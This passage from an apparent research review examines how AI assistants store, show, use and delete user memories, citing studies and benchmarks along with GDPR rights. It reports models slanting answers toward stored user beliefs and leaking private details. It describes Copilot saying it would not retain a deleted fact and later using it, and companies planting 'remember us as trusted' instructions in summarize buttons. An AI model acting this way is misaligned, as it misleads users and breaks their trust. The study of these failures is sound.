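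The interviewees saw ChatGPT's memory as unlike a person's because it was detailed, accurate and unemotional and did not forget. Their belief in its accuracy is a concern because it gives them little reason to check the memory, and roughly one in eleven of the entries that Dash and colleagues examined had weak or no support in the user's history. Twenty interviews can't establish how common such beliefs are, but they suggest that people can underestimate how much the assistant keeps while overestimating how reliable its memory is.

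Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) found even less awareness in earlier interviews for *Ghost of the past*. They spoke to 40 young people recruited on a Chinese campus, 39 of whom had used ChatGPT. Only 5 of the 40 understood how long-term memory worked. Others thought that memory covered a single dialogue, or that the system might share it with other users. Thirty had not noticed the message that appears when ChatGPT adds a memory. Memory was a new feature at the time, which must explain some of this, but a different team led by Zhang found similar confusion in the interviews it published in 2025.

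Thirty-five of the 40 participants had never opened the page for managing memories, which the researchers considered hard to find. Of the other five, three deleted everything because of the privacy risk, and two kept everything despite it. None reported going through the entries and correcting one. Five people are too few to generalize from, but a plain list that doesn't show which entries matter may encourage such all-or-nothing decisions.

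### A display that comes to the user

Zhang, Ye and colleagues responded with MemoAnalyzer, a browser plug-in that appears beside the chat, so users don't have to go looking for it. After the user enters a message, GPT-4o reads the current dialogue and all the stored memories, and lists the private information that someone could infer from them. Each item appears as a block, coloured from blue for less sensitive information to red for highly sensitive. The block is more transparent when the model is less confident in the inference.

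Clicking a block shows the messages and memories behind the inference, with the relevant words highlighted. The user can then edit the text or delete the memory. This addresses cases where several dull entries together reveal something private. In the pregnancy example, the plug-in might show "may be expecting a child" in red, with the lines about coffee, the flat and parental leave underneath.

MemoAnalyzer shows what a model could infer, which may differ from what the assistant has inferred or stored. GPT-4o also writes the explanation, because the researchers prompted it to name the messages and keywords it had used. That explanation can be plausible but wrong.

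In the evaluation, 36 people did everyday tasks over five days with each of three systems: MemoAnalyzer, an imitation of ChatGPT's memory, and a version with no memory in which they copied and pasted what they needed. They spent about 30 seconds managing private information with MemoAnalyzer and 24 seconds with the ChatGPT-style system. Total task times did not differ significantly except on the first day, when the version without memory was slower. Users revised their information more often with MemoAnalyzer.

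To measure the effect on privacy, the researchers had language models infer as much private information as they could from the histories of 25 participants after the fifth day. GPT-4o found 22.3% fewer items in the MemoAnalyzer histories than in the ChatGPT-style ones, but only 4.6% fewer than in those from the version without memory. Going without memory would therefore probably have given people most of the measured benefit, although MemoAnalyzer let them keep memory and they found using it much less effort than copying and pasting.

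Participants liked the display. Twenty-nine of the 36 commented that the notifications made them more aware of private information, and 19 reported greater trust. But they were taking part in a paid study of privacy, on video, with disguised personal details and interviews about how they handled private information, so they were likely to read the notifications. Clicks rose and then fell within the five days. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign that users had dealt with the risks, but the novelty could also have been wearing off, and five days is too short to tell.

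### Full display when few people look

The case for showing everything is that a partial display can't reassure anyone. If a complete list omits something, the assistant hasn't stored it, but ChatGPT may have stored things that its summary omits. One objection is that hardly anyone will read the list. In the campus interviews, only one person in eight had ever opened the page, and older research found similar or lower readership for privacy policies. Zhang, Ye and colleagues cite a 2002 count in which 0.3% of Yahoo's users read its privacy policy, rising to 1% after a public controversy. In a later experiment, none of the 120 participants opened the policy of an invented search engine, though 26% of people joining a simulated social network looked at one.

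Users are somewhat more likely to read memory pages than those comparisons suggest. A privacy policy is a long legal text that is the same for everybody, while a memory page is about the reader, which people tend to find more interesting. Users also have a practical reason to open the page when an answer goes wrong. Even so, it is unrealistic to expect most users to read their memories regularly, and a company should not assume that users know what is on a settings page just because the page exists.

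Few people read the page showing what is stored, which is a better reason not to rely on it than to leave it incomplete. Those who do open it often have a particular worry, such as a health condition or a former partner, and need to be able to trust what they find. Full records also help people who never look at them, because researchers can use them. Dash and colleagues could show how ChatGPT formed memories only because the 80 participants had obtained their complete histories, and a high-level summary would have been of little use.

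An interface can show users everything the assistant has stored without making them read it all at once. As in Memory Sandbox, a short summary, such as a paragraph about food, could expand to show the stored text. Users in a hurry could read only the summary, while those who suspect a problem could check every entry. Some users will never open the settings, so some information has to appear in the chat, either as sources beside an answer or as a notice when the assistant saves something.

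Notices are easy to overlook, and 30 interviewees had missed ChatGPT's. Anthropic uses them sparingly. By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health or religion. If a user chooses to include them, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves one. Claude does not save these topics in older versions of the mobile app, which cannot show the notice.

In Dash and colleagues' data, ChatGPT saved an entry with special-category data about once for every 160 user messages. If Claude saved sensitive details at a similar rate, a person who sends 20 messages a day would see such a notice about every eight days. That seems infrequent enough for people to keep reading the notices, although someone who uses the assistant mainly to talk about their health would see far more.

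## Showing which memories shaped an answer

A settings page can show the woman with the shellfish allergy that the assistant has stored her allergy, but not whether it affected the recipe she just received. If the recipe contains prawns, the search may have missed the entry, or the model may have received it but failed to use it. A recipe without prawns doesn't show that the entry was used, since the model might have left them out anyway.

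### Stored memories that never reach the model

In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) measured how often a search misses memories needed to answer a question. Their main test used 30 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that pairs each question with a long chat history. Each question, such as how much time a user had spent on video games in total, required information from several separate remarks. Together, the answers required 113 memories. Each memory was one turn of a conversation, and a store held 487 memories on average.

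The software compared each question's meaning with that of every stored memory and gave the model the closest matches, up to six. The researchers repeated the search 90 times, removing some memories at random each time so that lower-ranked ones could move up. Even so, the search never retrieved 61 of the 113 required memories (54%). It retrieved 37 of them more than 80% of the time and the other 15 less often.

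In one case, the model had to identify which streaming service the user had started using most recently. The answer was Disney+, and the user had mentioned watching a documentary there during a free trial the month before. That remark ranked 23rd out of 458 for similarity to the question, too low for one of the six places. When any required memory was missing, the model was right only about 20% of the time, compared with 73% when it had them all.

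The 54% comes from a demanding test, with a small search model, only six places and questions that need several memories. An assistant that puts every memory into the prompt would not have this problem. But Behnam and Wang also found the problem in Mem0, a memory system already in use, which never returned 28% of the required memories, even with 20 results per search. Longer lists of results helped little, because Mem0 would have had to return 138 results from stores that averaged 291 to recover half of the missing memories.

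Psychologists distinguish between available and accessible memories because the right cue can often help people recall something they seemed to have forgotten. Behnam and Wang apply the same distinction to assistants. The Disney+ remark was stored but not accessible for that question. A user who saw it on a memory page would reasonably assume that the assistant could use it.

Labelling each entry on a page of stored memories "accessible" or "inaccessible" could not solve this, because the same remark might come up immediately if the user asked about documentaries. The interface has to show, with each answer, which memories the assistant used.

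### Sources below an answer

ChatGPT shows users some of what shaped an answer. When it uses personal context, a list called Sources may appear below the reply. The list can include past chats, saved memories, files, emails from a connected account and custom instructions (standing guidance the user has written). Depending on the item, the user may be able to open, correct or delete it, or mark it as relevant or not relevant.

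OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Memory can affect an answer indirectly. For example, ChatGPT may use a person's dietary preferences to write a web search for restaurants, and the user doesn't see what the search would have found without those preferences. An answer with no Sources list may therefore still have been shaped by memory. Sources also does not appear when a user shares a conversation through a link, so a colleague who reads it cannot tell which personal material contributed.

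Even an incomplete list is useful because it shows people a memory at the moment it matters. It could also expose planted entries. *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), a CJR article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers. They found that 31 companies had tried to put instructions into "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. A user who found such an entry listed below a product recommendation would have good reason to distrust the recommendation.

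### Testing whether a memory mattered

A list of retrieved items shows what went into the prompt, but not what difference each item made. To find that out, one has to compare answers with and without the item. For the allergy and a request for a paella recipe, the test would go as follows:

1. Choose an outcome to measure, such as whether the recipe leaves out prawns.
2. Generate 20 answers with the allergy in the prompt.
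3. Remove the allergy, keep everything else the same, and generate 20 more.
4. Compare how often the two sets of recipes leave out prawns.

If 19 of the first 20 recipes leave out prawns and 8 of the second 20 do, the allergy has an estimated effect of 95% − 40% = 55 percentage points. One answer of each kind would not be enough, because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. If the allergy had no effect and the model left out prawns half the time anyway, a single pair of answers would still differ half the time by chance.

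The test can mislead if it only removes the entry from the store. If the search never retrieves the entry, the prompts are the same with and without it, so the test shows no effect however useful the entry might be. This happened with the Disney+ remark, where changing the store never changed what the model received in 90 trials. But when Behnam and Wang put the remark directly into the prompt in six trials, the answers scored about 0.70 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With so few trials, that estimate is rough (standard error 0.33).

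They express the relationship for a given question as a product:

*U* = *P* × *U*ᵣ

Here *U* is the effect of having the memory in the store, *P* is the probability that the search retrieves it, and *U*ᵣ is its effect once it is in the prompt. If the allergy memory has a 55-point effect in the prompt but the search finds it for only one paella request in five, storing it has an average effect of only 11 points. The entry is fine, and rewording it might not help unless that made it easier to find.

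Duplicates complicate the comparison. If an old chat also mentions the allergy, removing only the saved memory may not change the answer, even though the model is using the information. Removing a memory also makes room for another. Behnam and Wang therefore hold the number of memories constant when they define the effect, so they compare a memory with the next one in line to replace it.

The same study shows why it is risky to treat a retrieved item as support for an answer. One question was how many hours a user had spent on games in total, and the correct answer was 140. The sum required a remark about spending 10 hours on one game, but adding that remark to the prompt lowered the score by about 0.26 because the model tended to report 10 hours as the total. In a list of sources, the remark would look like good evidence for this wrong answer.

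Generating 40 answers to check every answer would be wasteful, but an interface could offer the test on request. Behnam and Wang spent $193 on about 80,000 calls to Gemini 3.7 Flash, or roughly a quarter of a cent each, and most of the answers were short. At that price, a 40-answer test would cost about ten cents, though long answers from a larger model would cost more. Users can already make a crude comparison by repeating a question in a chat without memory, but this removes every memory at once.

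A with-and-without test also does not show where a mistake began. An assistant may store a preference correctly in March, overwrite it with a bad update in May and give a poor answer in July. An ordinary log lists these events in order among thousands of others, without showing that the July answer depended on the May update. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead records which operation produced each piece of text and which later operations used it. Software can then follow a fact from the original message through storage, updates and recall to the answer.

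In a test on 160 failures that people had already diagnosed by hand, the best automatic method found the faulty operation in 46% of them. It started from the correct answer, which a user with a real question does not have. For now, this kind of tracing is more useful to developers than to users.

### What users need to catch

A memory can also do harm when it reaches the model but shouldn't affect the answer. Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark, PersistBench, covers two such problems. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of a person's life affects an answer about another, where it is irrelevant. The worst combination in the benchmark was memories about education affecting answers about health. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model slants an answer towards a stored belief or trait of the user. Suppose the store contains "thinks index funds are a scam" and the user asks how pension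 funds usually invest. A sycophantic answer might exaggerate the risks of index funds instead of giving a neutral explanation.

The benchmark has 500 cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories. Each of the two kinds of misuse has 200 cases. In the other 100, a good answer needs the memories, so a model cannot do well by ignoring them. Each of 18 models answered every question in the misuse cases three times. A language model rated how far memories had inappropriately influenced each answer, and a model failed a case if any of its three answers was bad.

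| Model | Wrong-domain use | Sycophancy | Failure to use needed memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates do not measure how often the problems occur in ordinary use, because the researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, then kept the ones that other models also failed. Counting a case as failed if the model fails any of three attempts also raises the rates. Llama 4 Maverick failed 32% of the wrong-domain cases on a single attempt, but 59% at least once in three attempts. The companies have since released newer models.

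The benchmark gives good evidence that the memories caused many of the failures. When the researchers swapped each set of memories for one from another case, wrong-domain failures became 2 to 12 times less common. Switching memory off also reduced sycophancy substantially, though some remained.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without a student's chat history. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had decided that all ten posters had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done something wrong.

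The models received either the student's full conversations or a memory profile that a model had extracted from them. The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers without any history and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of history.

| Model | No history | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
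| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the student. Length alone also had an effect in some models. Unrelated conversations with no information about the student raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers built their own profiles because they could not test the memory features of commercial products directly, and those products may behave differently.

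The students also read pairs of short political explanations, one written with their conversations in the prompt and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their own views. On average, including the conversations made no significant difference. But the explanations did move towards a student's views when the model could infer those views accurately, by about a quarter to half a point when the inference was very accurate. This kind of influence would be hard to show in a list of sources, because the model may have worked out someone's politics from many conversations, none of them about politics. CJR noted in April 2026 that no study had directly tested whether the same thing happens with news.

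Listing sources should help users notice wrong-domain use more than sycophancy. A user who sees a memory about school listed below an answer about medication can tell that something is wrong, but a user's own opinion looks normal below an answer that agrees with it. Users may also not look for a problem, since they tend to like such answers. CJR cites a study in *Science* in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use the models again.

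Jain and colleagues recommend that interfaces show which memory details informed each response and let users reduce personalization. They also suggest that a model could compare its answer with one written without any history, and offer another point of view if it had become too agreeable. The model would then be running a version of the with-and-without test where users are least likely to run it themselves.

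### Limiting where memories can be used

Users can avoid some of these problems by restricting recall. A recall policy withholds a memory from the model without deleting it. For example, a user might allow her health information to be used in answers about cooking and medicine but nowhere else. The software then has to decide whether each request is about one of those topics.

Stricter recall also keeps out useful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% cut wrong-domain failures from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use needed memories rose from 20% to 97%. Having a language model choose the memories was a better compromise for wrong-domain use. Those failures fell to 31%, while missed memories rose only from 19% to 27%. This method barely affected sycophancy,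 perhaps because a belief about the subject of a question looks relevant to the question.

Goel and colleagues tested a recall policy in HEAMS. In each of 729 tasks, an agent with access to personal information had to write a message to someone else. Only some of the details were appropriate for that recipient. In a message to a landlord, for example, a moving date would be appropriate but a medical diagnosis probably would not. Under the policy, a language model checked each retrieved memory and passed on sensitive information only if the task clearly needed it. When unsure, it withheld the memory.

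| Memory system | Tasks with a leak | Helpful answers | Helpful answers without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.88% | 33.88% | 33.20% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.74% | 94.79% | 26.75% |
| MilaMem | 57.61% | 74.90% | 30.86% |
| MilaMem with recall policy | 31.82% | 70.10% | 45.95% |

With the policy, the number of tasks with a leak fell from 420 to 232, while the number of helpful answers fell only from 546 to 511. That tradeoff is good for messages to other people, although almost a third of the tasks still leaked something. It could be harmful when someone uses a cooking assistant privately. If the assistant treated her prawn allergy as sensitive and could not tell whether a recipe required that information, it might ignore the allergy and suggest a dish with prawns. An interface could reduce this risk by listing withheld memories alongside the ones it used, so that she could allow the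 assistant to use the allergy and ask again.

The researchers wrote this policy themselves, and HEAMS does not yet test whether a system follows recall rules that users have written.

Scoped memory is a simpler approach. The user sets a boundary, so the software does not have to judge what is relevant. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats in a project can draw on one another but not on chats outside it, and outside chats cannot draw on the project. Someone could keep a job search in one project and questions about an illness in another. Locked chats can use regular memory, but messages sent while a chat is locked do not personalize regular chats.

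An unpersonalised temporary chat is the strictest option. It uses no existing memories, custom instructions or plugins, although OpenAI may use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations.

These boundaries are easier to understand than a policy that a model interprets, but they keep out helpful memories along with unwanted ones. If the woman with the allergy plans a team dinner in a project with its own memory, the assistant will not know about her allergy unless she mentions it there.

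## Correcting and deleting what was learned

Restricting recall keeps a memory out of some answers but leaves it in the store, which does not help a user who wants it corrected or deleted. Suppose the woman with the shellfish allergy has moved from Leeds to Madrid. ChatGPT has her old address in a chat about a sofa delivery, a saved memory from that chat, a sentence in her memory summary, and a tenancy agreement she uploaded. It also has three facts that depend on where she lived: her train to work takes 25 minutes, she is on UK time, and her gym is in Headingley, a suburb of Leeds.

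### Four different requests

If a user who has moved from Leeds to Madrid tells ChatGPT "Forget my old address", she could mean any of four things. She may want ChatGPT to correct the address, so that it looks for restaurants in Madrid. She may want it to stop mentioning Leeds, perhaps because she left after a divorce. She may want it to stop using the old address at all, even in answers that don't mention it. Or she may want every copy erased. OpenAI provides different controls for these requests, and most of them leave some information behind.

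| Request | ChatGPT's controls | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct this | Tell ChatGPT, edit the saved memory, or enter a correction in the memory summary | The old address in chats, files and emails |
| Stop mentioning it | "Don't mention this again" | The original source, and possibly some mentions |
| Stop using it | Tell ChatGPT not to use it, delete the saved memory, or turn memory off | Chats and files that contain it |
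| Erase it | Delete each copy separately | Logs of deleted saved memories, for up to 30 days |

According to OpenAI, "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to the information but does not delete its source. OpenAI presents using this button and telling ChatGPT not to use the information as two ways to make the same request, but users may care about the difference between mentioning information and using it. A user who asked ChatGPT not to mention Leeds again would notice if it did, but probably not if it planned her day around UK time without saying so.

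A successful correction can still keep what she wanted to remove. ChatGPT's background process might rewrite "lives in Leeds" as "moved from Leeds to Madrid in 2026", just as it puts a finished trip into the past tense. The new entry is accurate, and useful if she asks about forwarding her post, but it still records where she used to live.

### Removing every copy

To erase the address from ChatGPT, she would have to take these steps:

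1. Delete the saved memory.
2. Delete the sentence in the memory summary.
3. Delete the chat about the sofa and any other chat that contains the address, including archived ones.
4. Delete the tenancy agreement from her Library, where ChatGPT keeps uploaded files.
5. Disconnect Gmail if she has connected it and her inbox contains the address.
6. Check her custom instructions, which ChatGPT's memory can also draw on.
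7. Correct or delete the entries about her commute, time zone and gym.
8. After a few days, open a new chat and ask for a nearby gym without mentioning either city.

Deleting only the chat may leave the saved memory in place. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes deletion from ChatGPT's memory, chats, files and connected apps as separate operations. Deleting a chat can also remove more than the user wants, because ChatGPT can delete a whole chat but not a single message in it. If a user discussed her divorce settlement in the same chat as a sofa, she would lose both discussions.

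Several things could bring the address back. If she misses one chat that contains it, ChatGPT may draw on that chat the next time it updates her profile. Disconnecting Gmail prevents future access but leaves any chats in which ChatGPT has already used her emails. The "Delete and turn off memory" button clears what the summary shows but keeps her past chats, so turning memory back on could restore the address. Typing "Forget that I lived at 12 Mill Lane" puts the address into a new chat, which she can avoid by using the settings page.

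### Why later messages reveal a deleted fact

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples of failed deletion in three commercial assistants. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it repeated the fact in its next reply. When a user removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories, Copilot said it would not retain it, but later referred to it because it was still in the chat. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but its other replies still revealed that the user lived in Paris. These are single demonstrations, so they do not show how often deletion fails.

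The Gemini case follows from the way chat software puts earlier messages into the prompt for each new reply, so the reply can carry information from them. Suppose the woman says in the first message that she lives in Leeds, and ChatGPT acknowledges this in the second. In the third she asks about getting to York, and in the fourth ChatGPT tells her that the train takes about 25 minutes. If she deletes the first two messages, the fourth still narrows down where she lives. If the software later puts the fourth message into the prompt for an eighth, the information can spread again, even though that prompt never included the first message.

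Ohrimenko therefore defines deletion by what each reply could have drawn on. For a message *m*, the set of messages to delete is

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ ⋃ Dep(*m*′)

where the union covers every reply *m*′ that had *m* in its prompt. If message 1 was in the prompts for replies 2 and 4, and reply 4 was in the prompt for reply 8, then Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}.

In an ordinary chat, this rule would delete far too much. Each prompt normally includes the latest exchange, so every reply depends on the one before it, and deleting one message would mean deleting everything after it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the new question, and records which messages went into which prompt. When a user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the recorded links, and deletes everything it reaches.

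Ohrimenko tested this with two small OpenAI models. The table shows how often they correctly answered questions about facts that were supposed to be deleted, before and after the deletion request. One test set used everyday facts about invented people, and the other used longer facts about invented authors.

| Model and system | Everyday facts: before | After | Author facts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
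| GPT-4.1 nano, ordinary memory | 100% | 96% | 75% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% | 95% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, no memory | 1% | 1% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, ordinary memory | 100% | 98.5% | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5 nano, DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, no memory | 1.7% | 1.7% | 35% | 35% |

After deletion, DeLLM did about as well as a model that had never received the facts and had to guess. With ordinary memory, asking the model to forget had little effect. GPT-5 nano even got better at answering questions about the authors, possibly because each request repeated the fact closer to the question.

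DeLLM kept the facts that nobody had asked it to remove. In a smaller test, deleting messages purely by similarity, with a threshold loose enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate, cut accuracy on the remaining facts from 100% to 25.8%. DeLLM's main weakness was ordinary recall, because five messages sometimes left out the answer. Across 100 long conversations, GPT-4.1 nano answered 79% of questions correctly with DeLLM, compared with 84% when it had the whole conversation.

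However, deleting the woman's address with DeLLM would probably leave her remark about her gym in Headingley in place. DeLLM tracks how the model's replies depend on earlier messages, but not how one statement by the user relates to another. Ohrimenko gives the example of a user who says "I live in Paris" and separately mentions running by the Seine. The test requests also quoted the statement to remove, which makes deletion easier than with a request like "forget where I used to live".

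### Summaries, backups and the cost of thorough deletion

An assistant that writes summaries and extracts facts creates further copies of what the user tells it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who tells her assistant a door code. The assistant puts the code into a summary that evening and into a profile a week later. Even if Alice deletes her message, the code survives in both, and perhaps also in a backup or in parts of the database not yet overwritten. Ameur and colleagues also found that the version of the memory system Mem0 they examined writes the text of a deleted memory into a separate history table.

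Their system, LinEra, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model read when writing it. Destroying the key to Alice's message therefore makes the summary and the profile entry unreadable too, along with any backup copies. In a test with 71 planted secrets, an attacker who obtained every file and all the current keys recovered 70 after ordinary deletion. When each memory had an independent key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied the secrets into other memories. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none.

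This thoroughness also destroys memories that have nothing to do with the secret. If a derived memory draws on *f* messages and the user deletes a randomly chosen share *p* of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1% of messages are deleted, about 96% of memories derived from four messages each should survive, but only 37% of those derived from 100 messages each. In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of derived memories when the model had written them from four messages at a time, but 73% when it had summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries. Deleting a woman's address might therefore erase the only summary that mentions her allergy. Ameur and colleagues propose rewriting lost summaries from the remaining messages, which would restore the allergy without the address.

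Both systems would need an interface that shows people what else a deletion affects. Ohrimenko suggests listing the messages that will be deleted, with the reason for each, and asking the user to confirm. For the move to Madrid, the list could also include the commute, the time zone and the gym, and let the user update, keep or delete each one. Finding these related facts reliably is difficult. According to *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), it remains an open question how well personalized memory systems pass a deletion on to dependent facts.

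### How often edits and deletions work

Goel and colleagues tested such requests in HEAMS. Each of their 100 scenarios introduced related facts over several sessions. The researchers asked the agent about these facts, had the user change one and ask the agent to forget another, and then repeated the questions. A request counted as successful only if the agent answered correctly both before and after it. Without the first round of questions, an agent with no memory would have passed 94 of the 100 deletion tests because it had nothing to reveal.

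| Memory system | Successful deletions (100) | Successful edits (164) | How the tested version could delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| MilaMem | 47% | 3.05% | Hides up to five matching entries from search |
| Letta | 19% | 3.66% | Edits its core memory, but not its archive |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0% | 3.66% | Only if given the exact text |
| Mem0 | 0% | 2.44% | Not at all |
| Recent history placed in the prompt | 0% | 0.61% | Not at all |

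Some of the zeros reflect the test setup. Goel and colleagues connected each system through an adapter, software that translates between the system and the benchmark. Mem0 can delete a record if it receives the record's ID, but the adapter did not offer that function. The result therefore does not rule out that a product built on Mem0 could delete a memory from its settings page.

The test behind MilaMem's 47% measured only what the agent said. The entries stayed in its raw log, so even a successful deletion was closer to "stop using it" than to "erase it".

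The best edit rate, 3.66%, is 6 successes out of 164. Edits did worse than deletions partly because the questions concerned facts that depended on the changed one. In the woman's case, this would be like telling the assistant about Madrid and then asking about her time zone, which it could get wrong even with her new city on file. The software also recognized deletion requests and sent them to the delete operation before the model replied, but it stored corrections as ordinary new entries, so the old fact could remain beside the new one.

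Scoring was also stricter for edits than for deletions. After a deletion, the agent only had to avoid revealing the old value, but after an edit it had to give the new value without hedging or offering the old one as an alternative. An answer such as "You're on Spanish time now, unless you're still in Leeds" would fail, though a user might find it acceptable.

A second benchmark supports the view that dependent facts cause much of the difficulty. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests in invented conversations. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time when the question was about the same fact the user had replaced. But the old value was usually still in memory, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of attempts to extract it through methods such as role play or yes-or-no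 guesses. An assistant might therefore find restaurants in Madrid for the woman but still reveal her Leeds address to someone who picked up her phone.

Across all kinds of request, no system passed more than 2 out of 135 (1.5%). To pass, a system had to withhold the deleted information under every type of questioning and still answer three questions about unrelated facts. That is a high standard, but the systems also did poorly on plain questions, where the best memory system succeeded 40.6% of the time. Often the request changed nothing, because the system stored "please forget this" like any other message. Requests covering a whole topic or period were among the hardest, so "forget everything from my time in Leeds" would probably work less well than naming one fact.

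Systems also deleted or withheld too much. LangMem, another memory system, removed a street address that nobody had asked it to forget. A model that had the whole conversation in its prompt sometimes answered "I don't have that information" to questions about unrelated facts. A user who checked only whether the old address was gone would miss both problems.

### Expiry dates, version history and undo

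Some facts go out of date even if no one asks the assistant to change them. Mullick and Tüzün (2026) built Fortunate Recall, a system that applies different rules to different kinds of facts. "Flight at 6am tomorrow" expires after the flight. "Moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" does not.

Other facts fade gradually. A fact with a half-life of *h* days has a weight of 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* days, so it becomes less likely to reach the model. The basic half-life is 4 days for travel plans and similar arrangements, and 19 days for facts about identity, such as a job. After 12 days, a travel plan keeps an eighth of its weight and a job about two-thirds, although repeated use can make a fact last longer.

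In these tests, the system passed 75.8% of questions when the retrieved memories were up to date, but only 6% when they included an outdated one. A simpler version that applied the same rules to all facts, instead of sorting them into categories, retrieved correct information about as often. However, it led the model to invent answers to 24.2% of questions, compared with 12.0% for the full system.

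A faded fact stays in the store, but if a settings page labels an address "expired", the user may reasonably think it has been deleted. An interface should distinguish an entry that the assistant no longer uses from one that the company has erased. It could also let users set an expiry date themselves, such as the end of a tenancy. OpenAI does not list this option among ChatGPT's memory controls.

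Version history and undo help when a correction goes wrong, but both require the system to keep the old text. Kumiho, a design described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, never alters earlier versions. It marks one version as current and leaves the others out of normal searches. This helps a user who wants to know when the assistant changed her city, but it doesn't erase her old address.

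One solution would be to move deleted entries to a bin that the model can't read, show the date they will disappear, and let users empty the bin immediately. ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories on some plans, but OpenAI does not mention an undo for deletions. It may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, but not so that users can recover them.

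### Legal rights to correction and erasure

European law gives people the right to have their personal data corrected or erased, whether or not a product has controls for doing so. Under Article 16 of the GDPR, a person can require an organization to correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay, and to complete incomplete data. Article 17 gives a right to erasure on certain grounds. For example, the organization may no longer need the data for its original purpose, or the person may withdraw consent when there is no other legal basis for keeping it. Exceptions include data that the organization needs for a legal claim or must keep by law. An organization normally has one month to respond to a request, and can extend this by two months in complex cases.

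The woman could use Article 16 to correct "Lives in Leeds", which is now inaccurate. "Lived in Leeds until 2026" is accurate, so she would need a ground under Article 17 to have it removed. Xie and colleagues note that deleting inferences is a recognized difficulty in data protection law. A preference that the assistant has learned from her behaviour may have no stored entry to delete.

Regulators have begun to apply these rights to assistants that act for people and keep memories. The law firm Egemenoglu lists four data protection authorities that published documents on such systems between November 2025 and March 2026. Guidance from Spain's authority, the AEPD, addresses memory most directly. The law firm Freshfields summarizes it as saying that organizations must separate memory between users and between activities, set strict retention periods, and design memory to support access, correction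 and erasure. Linklaters, another law firm, adds that they need to know where personal data is, including in memories and logs, and which outside providers may hold it.

Under this approach, the organization does much of the work in the eight-step list above. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a legal briefing, explains that an organization must be able to locate everything a request might cover. With ChatGPT's ordinary controls, the user has to find each copy. According to Inside Privacy, a January 2026 report by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warned that organizations can also find it hard to honour requests for access and correction because of unclear data flows and exchanges between several agents.

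### Why deleting a memory does not undo training

If the woman's settings allowed it, OpenAI may already have used the chat about the sofa to train a model. Deleting the chat and the saved memory would not change that model's weights. A single mention of an address may have left no recoverable trace in them, but she has no practical way to check.

The most reliable remedy would be to retrain the model without her messages, which is very expensive. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the existing weights instead. Ohrimenko notes that people may still be able to extract the supposedly forgotten data. Modern training also has several stages, and *Always-On Agents* points out that the result of unlearning depends on their order. To match a model that had never received the data, a company would need a full record of how it trained the original.

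Changing the weights wouldn't be enough either if the address stayed in memory. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested this on two small open models, using three unlearning methods to remove information from the weights and then giving the models access to persistent memory. In five of six cases, the models got better at answering questions about the information they were supposed to have forgotten. A company that receives an erasure request therefore has to remove the information from both the weights and memory. Switching off the training setting protects the woman best if she does it before she types the address.

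## Exposing learned preferences and inferred traits

The controls for correcting and deleting memories work best on facts. A user who reads "lives in Leeds" knows at once whether it is right. Assistants also work out how people like things done, and these learned preferences are harder to show. The user may never have stated the preference, it may hold only in some situations, and it may not be stored as a sentence the user can correct.

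### Three short emails and a condolence letter

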